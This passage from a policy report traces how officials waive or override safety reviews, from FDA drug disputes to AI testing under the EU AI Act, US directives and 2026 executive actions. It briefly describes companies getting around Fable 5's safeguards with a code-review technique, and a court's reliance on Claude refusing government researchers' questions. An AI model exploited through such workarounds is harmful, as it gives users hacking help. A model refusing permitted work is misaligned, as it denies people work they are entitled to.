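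The government objected that a judge should not substitute his opinion for the FDA's expertise. According to SCOTUSblog, Korman answered that he was doing what the FDA's experts had wanted before Sebelius, who had no medical or scientific expertise, overruled them. He refused to suspend his order, and the government dropped its appeal, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Federal Judge Orders FDA to Broaden Access to Emergency Contraception*. The FDA approved the one-pill version for all ages on 20 June 2013, eighteen months after Sebelius blocked it.

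Secretary Sebelius could reasonably have argued that parents should have a say in whether a young girl takes such a pill. That is a question of values, and an elected government has a better claim than the FDA to decide it. Instead, she presented her objection as a gap in the data, so the judge could compare it with the FDA scientists' conclusions.

### The Pentagon and freeze-dried plasma

In 2017 the Defense Department tried to take some medical approvals away from the FDA. It had a legitimate complaint about plasma, the liquid part of blood, which helps stop bleeding in wounded soldiers. Hospitals store plasma frozen and must thaw it before use, which is rarely practical on a battlefield. The French army had a freeze-dried version that medics could mix with water in minutes, but the FDA had not approved it for American troops.

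The final text of that year's defence bill would have let the Pentagon authorise unapproved medical products for its forces in an emergency. The FDA and its supporters in Congress objected that the Pentagon lacked the expertise to judge safety and would be deciding whether to authorise products its own commanders wanted. Soldiers also have less freedom than civilian patients to refuse treatment.

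Congress compromised in a separate law, which the president signed on 12 December 2017, the same day as the defence act. The law repealed the Pentagon's new power before anyone could use it. In return, it widened the FDA's emergency powers to cover more threats to troops and required the agency to speed up reviews of products the military considers a priority. The FDA authorised the French plasma for military use in July 2018.

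The Pentagon got the product it wanted about seven months after losing the power it had requested. This timing supports its complaint that the FDA had been too slow, but also shows that Congress could fix the delay without removing the FDA as reviewer.

### Hydroxychloroquine

The Covid-19 pandemic tested the FDA's emergency powers on a much larger scale. In March 2020 President Trump began promoting hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, as a possible treatment. The evidence consisted mainly of laboratory experiments and a nonrandomized French study of 36 patients, which the journal retracted in 2024.

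On 28 March the FDA authorised the use of hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine from the government's stockpile for hospital patients who could not join a trial. It had to find only that the drugs might work. Rick Bright, who ran the government agency that requested the authorisation, later said in a whistleblower complaint that health officials had pressed him to make the drugs available far more widely, and that he had agreed to the hospital programme as a compromise. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, maintained that his agency followed the science. Because the FDA signed the authorisation itself, the reviewer was pressured but not formally overruled.

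Three days earlier, British researchers had begun to assign hospital patients at random to hydroxychloroquine or to usual care alone, as part of a trial called RECOVERY. They stopped enrolling patients for the drug on 5 June, when the early results showed no benefit. The final figures appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that autumn:

| | Hydroxychloroquine | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
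| Patients | 1,561 | 3,155 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 421 (27.0%) | 790 (25.0%) |
| Left hospital alive within 28 days | 59.6% | 62.9% |

The difference in deaths could have been due to chance. The results were consistent with anything from 3% fewer deaths to 23% more, so they ruled out a large benefit but did not prove that the drug caused deaths.

The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June after concluding that the drugs were unlikely to work against Covid-19 at the authorised doses and that the risk of heart problems outweighed any possible benefit. The authorisation had lasted eleven weeks, about as long as RECOVERY took to produce a result. Patients who took the drugs outside trials had faced the risks without adding much evidence about whether the drugs worked.

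### Two months of follow-up for Covid-19 vaccines

The next dispute was over how long to watch trial participants for side effects before authorising a vaccine. In September 2020 the FDA's vaccine reviewers wanted companies to follow at least half of them for two months after the last dose. Serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, and the longer follow-up would also show whether protection faded quickly. But for the trials then under way, waiting that long would make authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November almost impossible.

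The FDA sent its guidance to the White House budget office for clearance, which held it up. The president said the standard sounded political and that the White House might not approve it. On 6 October the reviewers published the two-month criterion anyway, in briefing papers for a public meeting of the FDA's outside vaccine advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, and the president called the new rules a "political hit job".

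In September the heads of nine vaccine makers had already weakened the White House's position by publicly promising not to seek authorisation until large trials had shown their products were safe and effective. Even if the White House had blocked the guidance, a company that applied early would have had to explain why it was ignoring the regulator's scientists.

Pfizer and its partner BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine worked, and applied on 20 November, once they had the safety data. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, after its advisers had voted 17 to 4 in favour. The two-month standard therefore seems to have delayed the application by less than two weeks, although Pfizer might have looked at its results sooner under a looser rule.

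Even a short delay mattered when more than a thousand Americans were dying of Covid-19 each day, but a vaccine protects only people who agree to take it. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, then recovered to 60% by November. Good trial news may explain much of the recovery, so nobody can say how much the reviewers' standard contributed. An authorisation that looked like a campaign event could easily have made fewer people willing to get vaccinated.

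### What emergency authorisation achieved

The Covid-19 vaccines are the strongest evidence that a government should be able to relax its ordinary approval standard in an emergency. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants. Of the 170 who caught the disease at least a week after their second dose, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases.

The FDA did not give the vaccine full approval until 23 August 2021, more than eight months after the emergency authorisation. By the end of June, vaccination had prevented about 279,000 deaths in the United States, according to a model that Alison Galvani and colleagues published with the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. That estimate depends on assumptions about how the virus would have spread without vaccination. The FDA might also have rushed an ordinary approval if it had lacked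 emergency power. But the virus was killing thousands of people a week, and given how well the vaccine protected against it, waiting for the usual approval process would clearly have led to many more deaths.

Emergency authorisation also lets a regulator revise its decision as evidence arrives. In April 2021 American health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of a rare and dangerous blood clot among nearly seven million doses. They allowed it again ten days later with a warning. No trial of ordinary size could have detected a risk that small, so a longer review before authorisation would probably have missed it.

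The vaccine record is better evidence for lowering the standard of proof than for overruling reviewers. FDA scientists examined the trial data, outside experts debated it in public, and the two-month standard remained in place. Officials used the same legal power to authorize hydroxychloroquine with almost no reliable evidence, and the drug did not help patients.

### Why some overrides lasted

Six disputes are too few to establish a rule, but how long an override lasted seems to have depended more on who could challenge it than on how sound it was. Sebelius had kept a product off the shelves, so women who wanted it could sue. No comparable plaintiff has come forward over the reactors that the Energy Department approved in 2025 and 2026.

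The Supreme Court upheld the Fermi 1 permit for a different reason. The company still needed a firm safety finding before it could run the reactor, so the permit settled less than its opponents feared. An AI law could similarly let a company train a frontier model after a provisional safety finding, but require a full evaluation before release. Douglas's objection would apply there too, since a company that had spent heavily on training would press hard for permission to sell the model.

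Hydroxychloroquine's authorisation depended on the drug's expected benefits continuing to outweigh its risks. A large trial soon produced evidence that they did not, and the drug lost its authorisation without a lawsuit or a new law. A permanent exemption would have been much harder to undo on the same evidence.

The FDA kept its role in the Pentagon dispute by accepting faster reviews, which addressed the military's best argument for bypassing it. In the vaccine dispute, the reviewers could publish their standard while the White House was holding up the official guidance. Brooks and his colleagues had no way to publish their doubts in 1956, and the public learned of them only because a commissioner who disagreed with the chairman read them aloud.

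## Which existing AI rules already let officials waive testing?

The main AI testing rules in the European Union and the US government had exceptions from the start. These exceptions let officials use a system before testing is finished. Most of the rules cover particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants or selecting targets.

### Temporary authorisation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, credit scoring, policing or ambulance dispatch. Others are safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system.

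That assessment often isn't independent, because for most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own system. Outside assessors are involved only for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and for products whose safety laws require them.

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, allow a specific high-risk system onto its country's market before the assessment is complete. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 46*, the authority needs a justified request and exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. These reasons do not include commercial competition. The authorisation lasts only while the assessment is under way, but the Act sets no maximum number of days.

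Suppose a flood overwhelms a region's emergency services, and they want an AI system that ranks calls by urgency. Its provider has not finished the assessment. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The provider or the emergency services ask the authority for an authorisation.
2. The authority may grant it only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.
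3. The authority informs the European Commission and the other member states.
4. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified.
5. If a member state objects, or the Commission has doubts of its own, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and then decides. The authority must withdraw an authorisation that the Commission finds unjustified.

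In the second step, asking for a waiver brings in a public authority that would not otherwise have examined the system before sale, because the provider would normally have assessed it alone. It is unclear how carefully the authority could examine the system during a flood.

Police and civil protection authorities may use the system first and request authorisation during or after the use if public security urgently requires it, or if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. Discarding the output would not undo an arrest already made because of it. The authority may also withhold sensitive operational data about police work from the Commission and other governments, which makes it harder for them to judge whether the use was justified.

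A company could challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts. A member of the public can complain to a market surveillance authority, but that authority may have granted the authorisation itself.

For AI in many regulated products, only the exceptions in the product's own safety law apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024) added emergency procedures for conformity assessment to several of these laws, including the machinery law.

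### Military and national security uses

The EU AI Act's largest exception applies without any official's approval. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not cover AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. The Act's reasons, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is a better framework for military AI.

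The Act also doesn't cover an army's use of a product already on sale for civilian or police use, even if nobody has modified the product, according to the text published by the data protection firm DATUREX. But a police force that borrows a military system for ordinary policing has to comply.

A government might describe border surveillance or crowd monitoring as national security. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. That argument may be weaker when applied to AI systems, because the case concerned communications companies' duties to hand over data, whereas the AI Act excludes national security work whoever carries it out.

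### No waiver for general-purpose models

Article 46 does not cover general-purpose models, and the Act has no comparable waiver for them. No waiver is needed, because developers can release these models without certification. Developers must themselves evaluate models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluation, but developers do not have to wait for it before releasing a model.

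The Commission can still reduce a developer's duties. If it accepts a company's argument that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the evaluation duty no longer applies to that model. It may also change the threshold, though the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change.

A developer that builds a high-risk product, such as a hiring assistant, on its own model would need a conformity assessment for the product. Since July 2026 the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of many such products, but the amending law does not expressly let it grant an Article 46 authorisation, so it is unclear who could waive the assessment.

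### Postponing certification

The EU's biggest override so far has been a delay. Duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

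The lawmakers' reasons were practical. Technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both behind schedule, so companies would have had to prove compliance without knowing what evidence regulators would accept. This is a fair objection, but the lawmakers also claimed that their changes would not reduce protection, which is hard to accept for a period when nobody has to complete the assessments.

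The Commission had proposed letting the duties start earlier if it decided the standards were ready. The final law sets fixed dates, so the duties will begin without a further decision. Lawmakers could still postpone them again, much as Congress repeatedly extended its ban on safety rules for private spaceflight.

For some systems the delay will last much longer, because the duties apply to a system already on sale only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can go on selling identical units for years without certification. Developers update AI systems often, so many systems will eventually lose this exemption, but the rule gives developers a reason to describe a large change as a small one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

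The power to waive assessments took effect before the duty to carry them out. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Prighter's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* places Article 46 in Section 5. Officials will therefore have little reason to use Article 46 before December 2027, and nobody can yet tell how freely they will grant authorisations.

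The Omnibus also contains a deeming clause. A high-risk system that meets the EU's separate cybersecurity law "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its conformity declaration covers them. This clause overrides much less than the American deeming clauses on timber sales, because the system must first meet another technical standard on the same subject.

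### Waivers in US civilian agencies

The current rules for how US government agencies use AI are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. They cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. An employee who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. The reviewer is independent of the project but still works for the agency that wants to use the system.

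If an agency cannot see the system's code or data, it can send test data to the vendor, which runs the test on its own product and returns the results.

Each agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these requirements for a specific system. The officer must assess the risks of that system in its setting and put one of two findings in writing:

- Meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights. For example, a veterans' hospital might conclude that months of testing would leave patients without a tool that detects sepsis.
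- Meeting it would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The second ground is much broader, because the memorandum does not define "unacceptable". The officer cannot delegate the decision and must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days, with supporting evidence. A waiver has no end date, but the officer must certify each year that it is still valid.

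The memorandum also expects the chief AI officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals, so the person who decides whether a test is an unacceptable obstacle is also responsible for getting AI into use.

An agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, or announce that it has no waivers. The memorandum does not require OMB to publish a total, so counting them means checking each agency's notices.

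Agencies can avoid the requirements without a waiver by running a pilot of limited scale and duration, as long as the chief AI officer certifies it and people can opt out where possible. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable, but the memorandum does not define how large or long a pilot may be.

An agency can also decide that a system is not high-impact. If the memorandum presumes that the use is high-impact, an official must explain the decision in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency must normally publish a summary. OMB sees the full explanation only if it asks. A waiver takes more work because it requires a risk assessment, so an official who wants to skip a test has a reason to dispute the high-impact label first.

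The memorandum gives the public no rights, so nobody can sue an agency just for breaking it. Someone who loses a benefit because of an untested system could still challenge that loss in court, and might use the missing test as evidence that the agency acted carelessly.

The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that also had a waiver process, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Administrations of both parties have therefore accepted the need for waivers. Neither memorandum governs the public release of frontier models, for which the federal government has only a voluntary testing framework.

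### Autonomous weapons

M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems. The main policy for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces can use them. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision, are exempt from this approval.

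The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts. The legal review and the directive's separate requirement to test the weapon still apply under a waiver, but senior officials outside the programme no longer have to check whether the testing was good enough.

Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole. There is a reasonable case for a waiver, since soldiers facing a new kind of drone may need a countermeasure within days, and a very senior civilian has to sign it. But that civilian helps run the organisation that wants the weapon, and no outsider checks whether the need is urgent.

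It is hard to know whether anyone has used the waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo" the senior review. As the outlet pointed out, either no weapon had met the conditions for a review or the Pentagon had waived the review for every weapon that did. Congress has since required annual reports to its defence committees on approvals and waivers.

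The directive may not keep its 2023 wording. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Two months earlier, the military had quietly revised its targeting doctrine to envision systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports. The doctrine adds that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

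Narrowing the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons could matter more than adding a new waiver, because a weapon that no longer counted as autonomous would need neither the review nor a waiver. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions.

### The Pentagon's barrier-removal board and its test office

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that treats testing and certification as possible "blockers" to rapid use. It created a barrier-removal board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy also aims to give the armed forces new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and argues that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI.

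Much of the Pentagon's AI testing policy consists of internal directives that no statute requires, so the board can waive them. Congress would have to write a test into law to stop the board from waiving it.

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether major weapons work in realistic combat conditions. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported to the defence secretary and to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon is effective. The secretary can still buy a weapon that gets a bad report, but Congress will know about it. Similarly, a 1957 law on reactor safety made the safety committee's advice public but didn't give the committee a veto.

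This protection may not help much with AI because it applies to major acquisition programmes, which the law identifies mainly by cost. A commercial model that the Pentagon buys as software will often fall outside that category.

In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors. The department said the office had been duplicating work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save about $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible because the armed services run their own tests, but Congress set up a separate office because those services also want the weapons. The director's legal duties did not change, and about half as many people now have to carry them out.

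### The clauses compared

| Rule | Who decides | Ground | Duration | Who is told | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 46 | National market surveillance authority | Public security, life and health, environment, key assets | Until the assessment is complete | Commission and member states | Member states have 15 days to object; the Commission can also intervene |
| Article 46, urgent route | Police or civil protection authority | Urgent public security need or imminent threat to life | Until the regulator rules on the request | The regulator, during or after use | The regulator can refuse and stop the use |
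| AI Act, Article 2(3) | Nobody has to sign | Exclusively military, defence or national security purpose | Permanent | Nobody | Dispute the purpose in court |
| Digital Omnibus | European Parliament and Council | Late standards and authorities | To December 2027 or August 2028; longer for unchanged older systems | Everyone, as a published law | EU courts, with narrow access for individuals |
| M-25-21 waiver | Agency's chief AI officer | Test would raise overall risk or impede critical operations | No end date; yearly certification | OMB within 30 days; public summary | No right to sue under the memorandum |
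| M-25-21 pilot | Agency's chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration | Length of the pilot | The agency's central records | No right to sue under the memorandum |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | No fixed limit | Congress's defence committees | Very difficult in court |

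## Must a frontier model be independently evaluated before release in the United States?

In early December 2026, no federal law required a frontier model to be independently evaluated before release. Some states have audit rules, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would make federal review compulsory, but none has passed. A civilian agency that skips a test required by M-25-21 has to sign a waiver and report it. But a president who wants a frontier model released without an evaluation can just not ask for one, because there is no requirement to waive.

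Federal policy on pre-release testing has come almost entirely from executive orders, which a president can withdraw with a signature.

### The 2023 order and its revocation

The federal government came closest to a testing duty with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the president's power to demand information from industry under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and what its safety tests had found.

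The order assumed that companies would test their models, and Linklaters, a law firm, lists testing as well as reporting among the order's requirements. But companies could do the testing themselves and release a model without waiting for anyone in government to read the results, even if they had reported alarming findings.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but had not finalized it. Trump did not have to show that the reports were useless or too expensive, as an agency would to drop a rule. If the reporting duty had been in a statute, he would have needed Congress to vote to repeal it.

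The government also had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

### From 90 days to 30

The Trump administration returned to testing in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. A draft order would have given the government 90 days with a new model before release. Companies and David Sacks, a technology investor who advised the president on AI, opposed the order, arguing that it would burden American business, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The White House called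 off a signing planned for May.

On 2 June the president signed a shorter version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access for "up to 30 days". It also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing.

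People disagreed about how much Sacks had won. According to a comment in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, he delayed the order but lost overall, because the president then signed practically the same document. CyberScoop thought the new version was much weaker, and from a reviewer's standpoint it clearly was. Early access is now limited to 30 days and has no minimum, so a company that hands over a model two days early is still within the framework. The early access period also ends when the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which may be well before the public gets it.

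Whether the review covers a model depends on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting officials from the White House and other agencies. As the order is worded, the review would not cover a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

Sacks wrote that officials had agreed with him to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not new versions of existing ones. The order contains no such limit, but the threshold is secret, so outsiders cannot check his account. If he is right, the limit matters a great deal, because developers release many small upgrades, and several can add up to a large change that no single release would reveal.

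### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the administration presented it to the leading developers. The administration did not plan to publish the framework and had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

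What the public knows comes from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes these reported terms:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. According to one of her sources, it clearly defines neither of those conditions.
- Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and not an early version.
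- Officials from several agencies run the review, with no single agency in charge.
- During the review the model stays in a secure environment, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

The limit on employees' access is stricter than anything in the order. Developers often use a new model internally for weeks before they sell it, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. A review that covered only public release would not address the risks from models before they are released.

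Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Yet review before release is most valuable for these models, because nobody can recall them afterward. Some of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which would have little reason to volunteer for review. American companies that publish weights worry that customers will prefer closed models the government seems to have approved.

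It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an adversary could learn which weaknesses the government is looking for. Those reasons don't apply to the length of the review or the definition of a covered model. If those are secret too, a journalist who learns that a company skipped the review cannot tell whether the framework applied to its model.

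CAISI, the government's own AI testing centre, has also become weaker. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), a new director appointed in April lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence, but those ties would also make it easier for the White House to soften a finding before anyone outside had seen it.

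### The White House accord

On 29 September the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised internal controls, external audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn these promises into binding rules.

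The companies set deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 each will hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

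An external audit would be better than a company checking itself. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and none of the dates announced in December comes with a promise to delay a model's release until the audit is finished. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press.

Breaking a voluntary commitment could still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. Someone harmed by a model might therefore cite the accord to argue that the developer was careless. That argument could help after an accident, but it gives nobody the power to stop a release.

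### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government can stop a model when it wants to. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed licensing, and shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public alongside the more powerful Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter about both models. It barred any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either one without an export licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

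Outsiders had tested Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. It said none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

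The suspension was based on a later discovery by other companies. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, six companies that were trying out the new model, Amazon among them, discovered a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave users everything Mythos 5 could do as a hacker. Anthropic, however, said officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

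Both sides had an interest in their version, because a workaround that unlocked everything would be a good reason to act within hours, while one that any rival model could match would not. An independent evaluation could have settled which it was, but the government did not publish one, or even the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic.

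The legal basis was also new. The June order's denial of licensing applies only to its own section on frontier models, and the order leaves agencies' other powers intact, so the Commerce Department turned to export law. It cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and another to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several problems with this:

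- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export.
- A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from everywhere.

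A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended soon afterwards, so the courts may never decide whether it had.

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Complying was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models, so its agreement is little evidence of what a company could safely refuse. TechTarget raises a similar doubt about developers that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts.

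Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. The company had added a classifier, which screens requests and blocks dangerous ones, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

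This is better evidence than the government offered for the suspension, because a government body had tested a specific fix. But the public had only the developer's account of the testers' conclusions. CAISI might have found the remaining risk small, or it might have praised the safeguards but also listed several weaknesses.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon by then. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", and the company objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

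In late February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop those restrictions. It had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that can bar contractors from using a company's products. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger.

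The Pentagon did not go through with the first threat, so its legality remains untested. The act can require a company to fill the government's orders first for a product it already makes. It is much less clear that the act can force a company to change the product or remove restrictions on its use. Biden had used the same act to get the results of developers' safety tests, and a president who reads it broadly might try to use it to obtain a model without its safeguards.

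Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth carried out the second threat. He announced the designation at the end of February and signed the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged each in a different court:

| Law | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 3252 | Federal district court in California | In August the judge ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation broke the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. |
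| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | On 25 September the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. |

The appeals court held that the 2018 law does not require a hostile motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. They relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the company had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic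 could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported it, arguing that Hegseth had reached his conclusion first and found reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse.

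The case concerned what the military may do with a model, and no evaluator's finding was in dispute. But the appeals court's approach would probably also help an official who overruled an evaluator on national security grounds. The official would need a reasonable explanation, and the judges would not ask whether the technical experts had the better argument.

The former officials also warned that developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for ones it dislikes. Anthropic's experience in 2026 partly supports that warning. The Pentagon penalised the company in March for refusing to remove limits, and the Commerce Department suspended its models in June because it thought the safeguards were too weak. The actions concerned different kinds of protection, so they did not strictly contradict each other, but neither department had published a standard that Anthropic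 could have followed.

### The case for keeping evaluation voluntary

Supporters of the voluntary system say it is fast. Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying a launch. Delay does harm, because the people who defend computer networks want the newest models as much as attackers do. But a compulsory review need not be slow. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days once it had built its Zero Energy test. A law could set a short deadline and pay for tests to be built in advance, though some dangers would take more than four days to test for.

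They also argue that regulation would help foreign competitors. The June order presents American leadership in AI as partly the result of cutting regulation, and a month's wait could matter when Chinese models are close behind. Among American companies, however, a rule that applied to everyone would distort competition less than the suspension did, because Anthropic's models were switched off while its rivals could keep selling theirs.

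The most serious argument is that a president could abuse the power to license models. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the order because it tried to avoid a compulsory licence, but warned the administration not to use testing to punish companies for political reasons. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who wants more scrutiny of AI, feared that officials would use the partnerships to press companies into changing their products. This fear is realistic, since the judge in the California case found that the government had retaliated against a developer for its opinions.

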